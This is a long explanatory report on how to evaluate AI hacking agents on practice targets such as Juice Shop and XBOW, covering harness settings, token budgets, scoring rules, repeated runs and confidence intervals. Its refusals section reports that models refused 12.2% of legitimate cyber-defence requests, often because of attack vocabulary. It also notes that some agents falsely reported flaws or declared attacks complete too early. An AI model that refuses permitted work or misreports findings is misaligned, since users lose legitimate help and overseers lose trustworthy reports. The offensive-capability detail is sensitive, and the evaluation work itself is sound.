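Specialised harnesses scored higher than Codex. MAPTA, in which separate agents coordinate the attack, carry it out and check the result, scored 76.9% with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 67.3% with the same model. PentestGPT V2, which adds a memory and a search through possible attack paths, scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, or 5.2 percentage points more than Codex. Dhakal and colleagues took the MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 scores from the original papers and did not rerun the systems, so the budgets and the exact state of the tasks differed. They had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets before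 they could run them. The 5.2-point gap amounts to about five tasks and could easily be chance, since 22 tasks changed between solved and unsolved across Codex's two passes with GPT-5.

Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA, but they cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's run. In this comparison, the main benefits of the specialised harness were lower cost and fewer attempts.

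Newer models made more difference than either harness. Codex went from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, which is above the 91% that PentestGPT V2 had reached with Claude Opus 4.5. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 to $1.50 and then to $5.00, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, so the larger budget explains only a little of the gain. These results don't show that specialised harnesses have stopped being useful, because the plain agent with GPT-5.5 leaves only eight tasks unsolved in each pass, too few for any harness to show a large advantage. Claude Code also solved as many of the unpublished challenges in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* as the best purpose-built agent, but at a higher cost.

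### Memory and temperature

A long attack produces more text than a model can read at once, a limit called its context window. Some harnesses delete the oldest messages, while others replace them with a summary. If a deleted message contained a password, the agent has to find it again or do without it. McGrath's harness had no memory management and a context window of 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), which is enough for a few web replies but not for a long attack.

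Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero it nearly always takes the most probable one, and its choices vary more as the temperature rises. McGrath chose 0.3 and describes the outputs as deterministic, but some randomness remains at that setting.

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, top-p and maximum reply length on 50 capture-the-flag tasks, only a few of them about web applications. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at a temperature of 1.0, solving 38 tasks. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.6, solving 21, but its results hardly changed across the temperature range. Top-p limits the model's choice to the most probable tokens, and a value of 1.0 removes the limit. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with top-p at 1.0 and 32 to 34 at most lower values. Doubling the maximum reply length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cut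 the number of tasks GPT-4.1 solved from 20 to 10.

Shao and colleagues recommend high temperature and top-p for strong models. However, Claude's best results for temperature, top-p and reply length all come from the same combination of settings, the default. If Shao and colleagues used a single set of runs for that combination, one lucky set would produce all three peaks. It is safer to conclude that these settings can matter and that the best values differ between models. Evaluators should at least use the same settings for every model or explain why they differ. In Erdem's study, Claude accidentally ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3, and the harness also gave the models unequal memory.

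### Limits on steps, time and cost

Every harness has to limit the agent's run, and evaluators set the limit in different units. A step limit favours an agent with a shell, because running a script that sends a thousand requests counts as one step. A time limit penalises a model on a slow or overloaded server. A dollar limit allows fewer tokens from an expensive model, and the number of tokens it allows changes when prices change. Each of these units is acceptable, but converting a limit from one to another after the run is difficult.

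Small budgets did little harm in McGrath's test, where the models needed between 1.7 and 3.3 turns on average, but budget size matters on harder tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested agents on their own private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. At the 50 million limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

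The budget can change a test's conclusion as well as its score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a task, measured in skilled human working time, the best models could complete with an 80% success rate. The estimate rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also makes progress look slower than it is. These were not specifically web tasks, and a suite as easy as XBOW's would probably show a smaller effect.

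For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting success as a curve over different budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes how to do this without repeating the whole test at each budget: the evaluator runs each task once with a large budget, then counts how many successes came before each lower limit. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, the resulting curves rose with both money and tokens. The method is less reliable if the agent can see its remaining budget, because an agent that knows it has little left may try the most promising attack first.

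If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the agent can do. If the score has levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, or the harness may be limiting it, for example by deleting information that a longer attack would need.

Deciding whether automated attacks are worth paying for requires knowing the cost per success. This is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes, and most of it comes from failed attempts. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, a successful attempt cost $0.44 on average and a failed one $3.47. Setting a very low budget stops runs that were about to succeed, while setting a very high one wastes money on runs that went wrong much earlier. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget that gives the lowest cost per success.

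### Refusals and safeguards

An agent also fails a task when the model declines to attempt it. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests for help with attacks, and may add separate filters that check prompts and replies. A refusal or a filter can end a run before the agent sends anything to the target. This lowers the score, even though the run provides no evidence about whether the model could have exploited the flaw.

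Models also refuse legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. The rate was 19.5% for the most safety-focused of three models and 6.6% for an open-source one. Models refused requests containing typical attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without it. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores from the same model on the same target if they described the task differently.

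CyberBench results show how much refusals might affect a ranking. Vals AI counts refusals as failures and marks the affected models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.36%, while a second entry for the same model, labeled "CVP", scores 74.58%. Vals AI does not explain the label, but relaxed safeguards are a plausible reason for the difference. GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th of 48 with 41.07%, far behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.31%, even though OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) had named Astra the company's first model to reach its Critical level of hacking ability. Astra's tests lasted only about four minutes on average, compared with almost eleven for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would fit a model that often stopped at the start. CyberBench mostly covers memory errors in compiled programs, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models attack web applications.

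Sometimes the provider's system blocks a request and passes it to another model to answer, so the result partly reflects that other model's ability. Vals AI identifies these cases and offers a second score that counts them as failures.

Evaluators also have to distinguish refusals from technical faults. An early draft of Erdem's paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem then checked the complete logs and found that every supposed refusal was an error message from an overloaded server. These errors, which were unrelated to Claude's safeguards or ability, had cut short 39 of its 100 runs.

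Whether safeguards should be active depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of what members of the public can do with a product should use the product as sold and count refusals as failures. A test of the underlying model's ability needs access that the provider has approved for that purpose; otherwise the score is a lower bound. In both cases, evaluators must state which safeguards were active and report refusals separately from other failures. Otherwise, readers may mistake refusals for a lack of hacking ability and be surprised by what the model can do when someone gains access to it without safeguards.

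### Settings to disclose

The list below gives the settings a reader needs to interpret a score, with the values from Dhakal and colleagues' runs of Codex with GPT-5. They published their prompts, configurations and a table of all attempts, which is more than most groups do, but a few settings are missing from the paper itself.

- Target: all 104 tasks of the XBOW suite, about 40 of them with local repairs, which the researchers published as a patch. Each run had a new random flag.
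- Model: GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.
- Harness: Codex command-line program, version 0.142.5, in its default configuration.
- Tools: a shell on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security software. No dedicated browser tool for checking attacks.
- Guidance: the target's address and Codex's default system prompt, with no added security instructions. The exact wording is in the published files.
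- Memory: Codex's ordinary handling of the conversation, with no added long-term memory.
- Temperature and top-p: not stated in the paper.
- Budget: $0.75 per task. The paper mentions an equal time limit for all agents but not its length.
- Internet access: the harness blocked access to the host machine, but the researchers say their summary data cannot confirm every network address that the agent tried to reach.
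- Repetitions: two complete passes, with 70 tasks solved in each and 59 solved in both.
- Resources used: $27.71 per pass, and 183.7 million tokens over both passes.
- Safeguards and refusals: the paper states neither which of OpenAI's safeguards were active nor how many runs ended in a refusal.

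## Deciding what counts as a solved challenge

After a run, the evaluator has a log of requests and replies and needs a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The rule can count a success when no attack worked (a false success) or miss an attack that did work (a false failure). Evaluators mostly rely on the application's own challenge counter, a recovered flag, a string in the server's response, the final state of the target, a series of milestones, or a judged written report. All of these allow both kinds of error, so changing the rule can change the score even if the agent behaves the same way.

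### How Juice Shop detects a solve

Juice Shop's own code checks whether a challenge has been solved. OWASP explains that the shop removes these checks when it shows visitors the code behind a flaw, because a real application would not contain them. When a request has the effect that a challenge describes, the server marks the challenge as solved in its database and notifies the browser. An agent can trigger a check by sending requests to the API, without opening a page.

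Juice Shop's challenge counter registers effects, so its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the agent claims. But an agent can cause an effect without deliberately attacking the shop. OWASP's *Cheat detection* names two challenges that visitors often solve by accident. One is to provoke an error that the shop handles badly, which is a common by-product of other attacks. The other is to read the privacy policy, which an agent may do just because it opens every page it finds.

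One action can also solve two challenges. An agent that logs in by guessing the administrator's weak password solves both the challenge about that password and a separate challenge to log in as the administrator by any means. OWASP classifies the second as an injection challenge, so the score board shows a solved injection challenge even though the agent may never have tried injection.

The shop restores a visitor's progress from a cookie, which can also produce false successes. On OWASP's demonstration copy, 17 of the 112 challenges were already solved, so a test that began there would have started with a score of 15%. Visitors can also save their progress to a backup file and load the file into any other copy of the shop, so an agent that found one could raise its score without attacking anything.

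Nine of the 112 challenges require submitting information through the shop's contact form, such as the name and version of a vulnerable library. The counter records a solve once the agent sends the right words, whether the agent discovered the library in the shop or its model remembered the answer from a published solution.

False failures occur because many challenges require one exact result. One Juice Shop challenge requires a forged token for a particular user who does not exist, and another requires changing one customer's password to a specified value. An agent that forges a token for the real administrator has exploited the same kind of flaw with more serious consequences, but it has not solved the challenge. If the evaluator gave the agent the full text of the challenge, it is fair to count this as a failure to follow instructions, but an agent told only to break into the shop could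 not have known which name to use.

Juice Shop also gives each solve a "cheat score" between 0 and 1, based on how soon it follows the previous solve. OWASP assumes that an honest visitor needs at least 2 minutes for a one-star challenge and 12 for a six-star one, and adjusts these times if hints are off or a tutorial is available. The project's automatic tests, which work through the challenges in under a minute, score above 89%. Because an AI agent can send requests far faster than a person, the score may flag an honest attack and miss an agent that slowly copied a published solution. OWASP warns against relying on the score to punish or reward anyone.

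The counter is still useful as a list of possible successes. Evaluators can compare it before and after the run and trace each new solve in the traffic log.

### Flags, response strings and final states

A flag is simple to score because a program only has to compare two strings. In Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity*, the agent uses a tool called Check Flag to confirm that it has the right one. Scoring by flag can produce a false success if the agent reads the flag in a configuration file that the evaluator left open by mistake. It can also produce a false failure when the agent takes control of the server but doesn't find the flag or never submits it.

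For capture-the-flag events, Juice Shop can display a code, called a flag, next to each success notification. The flag appears because the counter has already marked the challenge as solved, so a count of flags has all the counter's errors and is not independent evidence.

Other evaluators search the server's responses for an expected string, as McGrath did. Suppose the evaluator treats the administrator's email address as a sign that the agent has read the user database. The shop might return that address in an error message that repeats what the agent typed, and the search would record a false success. The search would also miss a real success if the agent extracted the database in encoded form to get it past a filter. It is safer to search for a random string that the evaluator creates for each run and stores only in the data that the attack should expose.

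The evaluator can also ignore the responses and inspect the target after the run. If the task was to register an account with administrator rights, the database should contain a new one. Checking only the final state produces a false success if an earlier agent created the account and nobody reset the shop. It also produces a false failure if the task was to delete all five-star feedback and the agent does so but then crashes the server, because the restart restores the feedback.

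A check of the final state also misses attacks that only read data, such as viewing another user's basket. Evaluators therefore need response checks for attacks that disclose information and state checks for attacks that change something. A broad target such as Juice Shop has plenty of both kinds of attack.

### Credit for part of an attack

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that fails at the last step of an attack gets the same zero as one that never found the login page. Some benchmarks give partial credit to distinguish the two. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025) attaches milestones to each of its 33 tasks to show where agents get stuck. For the basket task, the milestones might be to register an account, find the request that contains the basket number, and obtain another customer's basket.

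Autonomous agents completed 21% of the tasks in AutoPenBench (about 7), and agents with human help completed 64% (about 21). A developer cannot tell from these totals which steps the agents needed help with, but milestones can show this.

Milestone scores can overstate or understate an agent's attacking skill. In the basket example, an agent could reach the first two of the three milestones by using the shop as any customer would, and so score 67% without attacking anything. An agent that succeeds by an unexpected route could lose credit for skipping a milestone. Evaluators can avoid the first problem by reporting full successes separately from milestones, and the second by awarding every milestone to any agent that reaches the goal.

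*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the stages of a penetration test one at a time. It has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, most of them based on real web software and well-known incidents, and professional testers wrote the reference answers. The benchmark scores five of the six stages. It leaves out the first, collecting basic information about the target, because standard tools handle it. In each stage, the model receives the testers' answer to the stage before, so an early mistake does not lower its later scores.

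| Stage | What the score measures | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering out those that do not apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Deciding what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing the attack program or command | Share that runs | 0.69 |
| Writing the attack program or command | Share that has the intended effect | 0.26 |
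| Repairing one that does not run | Share that runs after repair | 0.60 |

The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If the experts list 10 weaknesses and the model lists 12, of which 6 match, the two lists contain 16 different weaknesses and the score is 6/16, or 0.375. The model found 60% of the weaknesses the experts listed, but its six wrong suggestions lower its score. A real weakness that the experts had overlooked would also lower it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they say the models proposed no attack strategies beyond the experts' own.

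For the decision stage, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same N weaknesses:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here d is the difference between the model's rank and the experts' rank for one weakness. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average of 0.25 means the models' priorities were only weakly related to the experts'.

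The two scores for writing attacks are the most useful result for test designers. An evaluator who accepted any attack program that ran without an error would have reported 69%, but only 26% did what they were supposed to do. The true share may be lower. The paper's formula divides successes by all attempts, but according to the text, the researchers assessed only the programs that ran. If 26% is a share of those, only about 18% of all the programs worked. The repair score has the same weakness as the 69%, because it counts any repaired program that runs as a success, even if the program achieves nothing.

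Yang and colleagues also tested complete attacks, counting a run as successful if it reached the last step of the attack that the experts had recorded, usually control of the server. A simple program that took GPT-4o through the five stages in order succeeded in 31% of runs. The success rate rose to 50% when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's list of weaknesses with the experts' list, to 53% when they also replaced its selection, and to 67% when they replaced its priorities as well.

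The paper concludes that the decision stage made the largest difference, but by its own figures the list of weaknesses added 19 percentage points and the priorities added 14. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones would surely do better, but replacing one stage's answer at a time is still a good way to find out why an agent fails.

### Finding, exploiting and reporting a flaw

A company that pays for a penetration test wants to know where its flaws are and how to reproduce them. Many of the models in Koyalwar's test identified the right flaw but could not exploit it. Other agents may exploit a flaw but describe it too poorly for a programmer to fix it. Hack The Box asks agents for a final report but does not focus its scoring on it, so an agent could capture every flag and still be of little use to a customer.

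A person or another language model scores a report by comparing it with a list of the target's known flaws. The judge may accept a convincing account of an attack that never took place. The judge may also reject a real flaw because it is missing from the list, or fail to recognise a listed flaw that is poorly described.

Terra Security's *From “100% on Juice Shop” to Production Reality* separates some of these questions in a comparison of the company's own product with four others on a private application. The company first measured how many of the known flaws each product reported exactly, and found 84% for its own and between 8% and 62% for the others. It then graded the evidence behind the claims it had accepted. Its own product had strong evidence for 9 of 11 claims, while one competitor that had matched 46% of the known flaws had strong evidence for only 2 of 7.

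The ranking is less convincing than the method, because Terra Security chose the application, wrote the list of flaws and judged the answers. The percentages are consistent with a list of only 13 flaws, in which case each flaw would account for almost 8 percentage points. The article's summary also gives the competitors' range as 8% to 46%, which leaves out the two highest-scoring ones.

The number of findings a tool reports can differ greatly from the number of challenges it solves. Ridge Security's *Agentic AI Pentest Showdown* (2026) compared the company's own product, RidgeGen, with two others, Shannon and Strix, on Juice Shop. All three used Gemini 3 Flash and started with only the address of a fresh copy of the shop. RidgeGen solved 21 of 110 challenges (19%) but reported 55 findings, all of which the company says it confirmed with evidence.

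Both numbers can be correct because they count different things. After RidgeGen forged a login token, it tried the token on every part of the shop that required a login, and Ridge Security recorded at least 12 separate access control findings in the process. Another tester might have combined several of these into one. The products were also not told to solve challenges, so a successful attack that matched no challenge added to the findings but not to the challenge counter.

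Shannon reported 27 findings, but Ridge Security found evidence of an actual attack for only 10. The others included template injection and insecure deserialization. Juice Shop's safety mode disables both flaws in a container, and Ridge Security ran the application from a Docker image. Unless the company had turned that mode off, Shannon may have reported flaws that were not there. Strix reported 6 findings, all with evidence. Shannon therefore ranks well ahead of Strix by number of findings but behind it by the share with evidence.

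The article reports a vendor's test of its own product and is inconsistent about the number of distinct findings. It gives 75 in one place and 70 in another, and its breakdown by category has 80 entries. RidgeGen alone found 38 of them, which is 54% of 70 or 51% of 75.

A test for buyers should therefore publish at least four numbers: how many known flaws the agent identified, how many it exploited, how many of its reports were false, and how many of its true reports were clear enough for another person to reproduce the flaw. An agent that lists every common class of flaw will identify many of the known ones, but a great many of its reports will be false.

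### What "a result on Juice Shop" has meant

Researchers and companies have used Juice Shop to measure different things. OWASP's working group ran its early test in 2025 using Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024). Later tests used other tasks and rules for success.

| Test | What the agent or tool attempted | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 (historical) | Five hacking tasks, with GPT-4o and Claude | Completed tasks |
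| *Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, 2025 | Security audit scenarios, 12 runs | 82.0% "success", with attack-like input logged as a successful probe |
| Ridge Security, 2026 (vendor's claim) | The whole shop, starting from its address | 21 of 110 challenges on the counter, and 55 reported findings |
| McGrath, 2026 | Eight selected challenges | Runs in which an expected string appeared |
| Erdem, 2026 | One SQL injection flaw | Runs in which the program sqlmap reported the flaw |
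| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Three flaws | Results on those three only |
| ZAP | Exploring the shop, without a language model | 91% of known addresses found |

The 82.0% figure cannot be the share of the 12 runs that succeeded, because nine successes would be 75.0% and ten would be 83.3%. It may be an average of partial scores.

Even tests that use the same counter can produce very different percentages from the same performance. Suppose an agent solves 44 challenges in an edition with 110, for a score of 40%. If ten of the 110 are disabled and the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 44%. If the evaluator reports only on a chosen set of 55 challenges that includes all 44, the score is 80%.

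On the demonstration copy, solving 44 challenges would give yet another score, 49%. OWASP listed 112 challenges there, but the host had disabled 17 and another 5 needed an outside service that was missing, which left 90.

On Juice Shop's score board, the panel that shows the number of solved challenges can mislead evaluators because it counts coding challenges as well as hacking challenges. In each of the 33 coding challenges, the visitor picks out the faulty lines of code and then chooses a repair from three or four options. The panel counts both steps, which adds 66 to the 112 hacking challenges for a total of 178. An evaluator who divides the panel's number of solves by 112 may be giving an agent credit for answering multiple-choice questions.

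Any of these denominators can be reasonable if the evaluator fixes it before the first run and publishes the list of challenges.

Terra Security complains about vendors who announce on LinkedIn that a new product "scores 100% on OWASP Juice Shop". The figure could refer to a handful of selected tasks, the classes of flaw that the product recognised, or the whole score board. Terra Security sells a competing product and so has reason to dismiss these claims, but no product could complete the whole score board in an ordinary container, because the safety mode disables some of the challenges.

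## Repeating runs and stating the uncertainty

An agent that solves a challenge in one run may fail it in the next, even with the same prompt, tools and target. Language models choose their words partly at random, and in an attack of twenty or thirty steps, a different command near the start can change everything that follows. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a single run a poor guide to an agent's average performance in *From Controlled to the Wild*. Yet hacking studies typically use only 1 to 10 runs per model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that researchers testing other agents also rely too often on a single run and rarely state how many they made.

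### Four hundred attacks on one host

Erdem, an independent researcher, ran four models 100 times each in March 2026 to measure how much the outcome varies between runs. The target was the rented machine with Juice Shop, a remote-login service (SSH) and a file server (FTP). Erdem calls it a honeypot, but it served only as a practice target. Each run could last at most 25 steps. The prompt described the test as authorised, named suitable tools and listed the phases of the attack in order.

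Each service had its own criterion for success. In Juice Shop, the scanner sqlmap had to report the injection flaw. On the remote-login service, the password-guessing program Hydra had to report a valid login. On the file server, the agent had to obtain a list of files that included the one holding credentials. A run that met all three criteria counted as full exploitation. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100.

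| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice Shop flaw reported | 69 | 92 | 69 | 44 |
| SSH login found | 63 | 92 | 83 | 42 |
| FTP files listed | 61 | 85 | 98 | 79 |
| All three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Two services | 2 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| One service | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| No service | 31 | 8 | 0 | 21 |

The models failed in different ways. Qwen usually declared the attack complete too early (52 runs), and in another 20 runs it gave up within three steps. GPT-4o-mini used up all its steps in 72 runs, although in 49 of those it had already exploited everything. It ran out of steps in 23 of its 44 failures and stopped too soon in the other 21. In eight of Gemini's 15 failures, a scan reported that the host seemed to be down. The host was up but did not answer pings, and the model gave up without trying a scan that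 does not need them.

Erdem used a lenient criterion for "full exploitation". Gemini listed the files in 85 runs but downloaded the credentials file in only 32 and read the credentials in 2, while Qwen read the credentials in 60. If full exploitation had required reading the credentials, Gemini could have had at most two successes.

Erdem also counted how many different attack strategies each model used, defining a strategy as the sequence of phases in a run. GPT-4o-mini used 98 in 100 runs, Qwen 69, Gemini 48 and Claude 28. Erdem suggests that a more varied model would cover more of a target over repeated runs. That is plausible, but the host had only three flaws, too few to test the idea. Run length may also explain some of the variety, because longer runs have more chances to differ and GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps, twice as many as Qwen.

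### Outages, temperature and memory

Claude's 61% success rate mostly reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were. Server errors cut short 39 of its 100 runs. Three other runs also had server errors but still reached full exploitation. Claude exploited all three services in all 58 runs without an error.

The errors also became more common during the seven hours of testing. Claude found the Juice Shop flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Erdem still includes Claude's rates in the statistical comparisons, where Gemini finds this flaw significantly more often than Claude. That difference could be due to an overloaded server rather than a weaker model.

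Claude ran at a higher temperature than the other models, so the variety of its strategies isn't comparable with theirs. Qwen's longer memory matters most for results that depend on remembering a password. Claude and Qwen also attacked one copy of the host, while Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another.

The runs were also not fully independent. sqlmap stores what it learns about a target, and Erdem did not clear this store between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs began with earlier results available. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps. But the success criterion for Juice Shop was a report from sqlmap, and a stored result could have made that report easier to get. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent a new workspace, as well as a new target, for every run.

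Erdem calls the three commercial models "frontier", but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini were their makers' small, cheap versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from mid-2025. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to models of late 2026. The study is more useful for what it shows about repeating runs. Erdem has published all 400 logs for others to check.

### Putting an interval around a success rate

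If an evaluator ran each model only five times, an agent could look perfect or incapable by chance. If Gemini's true rate of full exploitation is 85%, it would succeed in all five runs 44% of the time, and if Qwen's is 25%, it would fail all five 24% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a measured rate might be. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for counts of successes. With n runs, a measured success rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are

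[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 61 successes in 100 runs, the middle of the interval is (0.61 + 0.019)/1.038, or 0.606, and the interval extends 0.094 on either side, from 51% to 70%. Three successes in five runs give almost the same measured rate, 60%, but an interval from 23% to 88%. That result shows little more than that the agent sometimes succeeds.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. Claude's runs clearly broke the first assumption, because the outages came in clusters. An interval also covers only chance variation, so Erdem could not have learned from it that the harness was recording server errors as refusals.

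Many researchers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests with many questions. In small tests it can give absurd results. Three successes in five attempts give an interval from 17% to 103%, and five in five give an interval of zero width, which implies that the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval for five successes in five attempts is 57% to 100%.

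Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the two formulas on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true rates. The simpler formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title). Even with 100 questions, its 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. Their advice fits this field better than Miller's because the median hacking testbed has 15 tasks.

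Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With 15 successes in 30 runs, the Wilson interval still runs from 33% to 67%. Erdem estimates that 30 runs per model give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between success rates of 75% and 35%, and that detecting smaller differences takes closer to 100 runs.

Few evaluators can do that many runs on a large target. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, advise those who can't to report the average, the spread between runs, the size of any difference between agents and the result of a significance test. They warn that a non-significant result from a few runs is not evidence that two agents are equally good.

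Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent results, because this changes the behaviour under test. An agent that solves a challenge in 60% of runs at its normal temperature might solve it in every run, or in none, at temperature zero. The results would then be more consistent but a worse estimate of how the agent performs as people use it.

### Counting one success in several attempts

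Some researchers give an agent several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt works. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Qwen's success rate rises from 25% to 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) at k = 5, which triples the headline figure without any improvement in the agent.

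An attempt here means a complete new run. A script that tries a hundred basket numbers is part of one attempt, not a hundred. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a similar mistake in tests of programming ability, where evaluators count the test cases for one program as separate attempts in the formula.

In practice, p is unknown, and inserting a measured rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard correction. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

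pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For Qwen's 25 successes in 100, it gives 77% at k = 5, hardly different from 76%. The correction matters more when there are only a few runs.

An early study of website hacking shows how much the choice of measure can change a result. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five attempts at each of 15 flaws, with a limit of 10 minutes per attempt. The paper's headline success rate is 73.3%, because the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once. Only 32 of the 75 individual attempts (42.7%) worked, and the agent succeeded in all five attempts on just two flaws (13%). It exploited three of the 11 flaws only once, so a repeat of the study could easily have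 produced a lower headline rate.

A common misuse of the formula is to insert the average success rate. Here that rate is 42.7%, which gives a pass@5 of 94%, far above the 73.3% that the agent achieved. The estimate is too high because GPT-4 solved two flaws every time and four not at all, and more attempts at an easy flaw do not help solve a hard one. Evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results. The simple formula then gives 66%, which is too low because each rate comes from only five attempts, while the corrected formula gives 73.3%.

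### When one success is enough

Fang and colleagues justify using pass@k by pointing out that an attack needs to succeed only once. An attacker who copies a customer database on the fifth try gets the same data as one who copies it on the first. Pass@k is therefore a reasonable measure for a safety team that wants to know what a patient attacker could do with a model.

The argument assumes that failed attempts are cheap and go unnoticed. This is usually true on a practice target, but a company's security team might block the attacker after the first failure, preventing the next four attempts. The choice of k also needs a justification, because a large enough k makes almost any agent look dangerous. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a pass@50 of 92%. Those 50 attempts cost 50 times as much as one, so the figure means little without the total budget.

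A company that uses an agent to check its own software has more reason to care about reliability. If the agent finds a flaw in only a quarter of its runs, a report that doesn't mention the flaw is weak evidence that the software is safe. One measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, this is p^k, which is 0.1% when p = 0.25 and k = 5.

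An agent can solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on 87 agent tasks, each repeated five times. The agent passed 24 of them at least once (28%) but only 12 every time (14%). *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) ran each of its penetration tests three times and found that Claude Code did not consistently solve about 25% of them. The paper's own system, which adds a structured planner to the language model, succeeded in all three attempts at every task. Its costs also varied much less from run to run, which makes budgeting easier.

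Conde and colleagues propose another way to use repeated runs on a large target, which is to combine the findings from several runs, remove duplicates and score the result as one campaign. Two agents might both average ten flaws per run, but if one finds the same ten every time and the other finds a different set, the second will have found far more after five runs. The method suits Juice Shop because a single run is unlikely to reach every part of it, and it resembles the way companies repeat penetration tests over the years. For a fair comparison, both agents need the same number of runs.

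### Why challenges in one application are not independent

Some of Juice Shop's challenges depend on others, so an evaluator with only one run cannot treat the challenges as a sample of independent results. The Wilson formula assumes this independence. If the agent solves 56 of 112 challenges, the formula with n = 112 gives an interval from 41% to 59%.

Erdem's data show the same dependence between the three services on one host. If Gemini's successes on them had been independent, it would have exploited all three in 72% of runs (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.85) and none in about one run in a thousand. It actually exploited all three in 85% of runs and none in eight runs. The dependence arose because Gemini stopped after the first scan in those eight runs, and stopping early caused it to fail on all three services at once.

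Results that tend to succeed or fail together form a cluster. Miller gives a correction for the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j in the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Treating Gemini's 300 service results as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Treating each run as a cluster of three raises it to 2.8 points, so the 300 results hold about as much information as 120 independent ones. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

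The correction needs a fair number of clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered tests, the corrected intervals were still unreliable, and only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters worked at every sample size. On Juice Shop, the evaluator would also have to decide which challenges belong together, because there is no authoritative list of related challenges.

Treating the whole run as the unit of analysis is simpler. If an agent attacks 20 fresh copies of the shop, the evaluator has 20 totals and can calculate their average and spread. The spread already reflects any dependence between challenges. The resulting interval describes how the agent performs on this set of challenges with this harness, which is enough for many tests.

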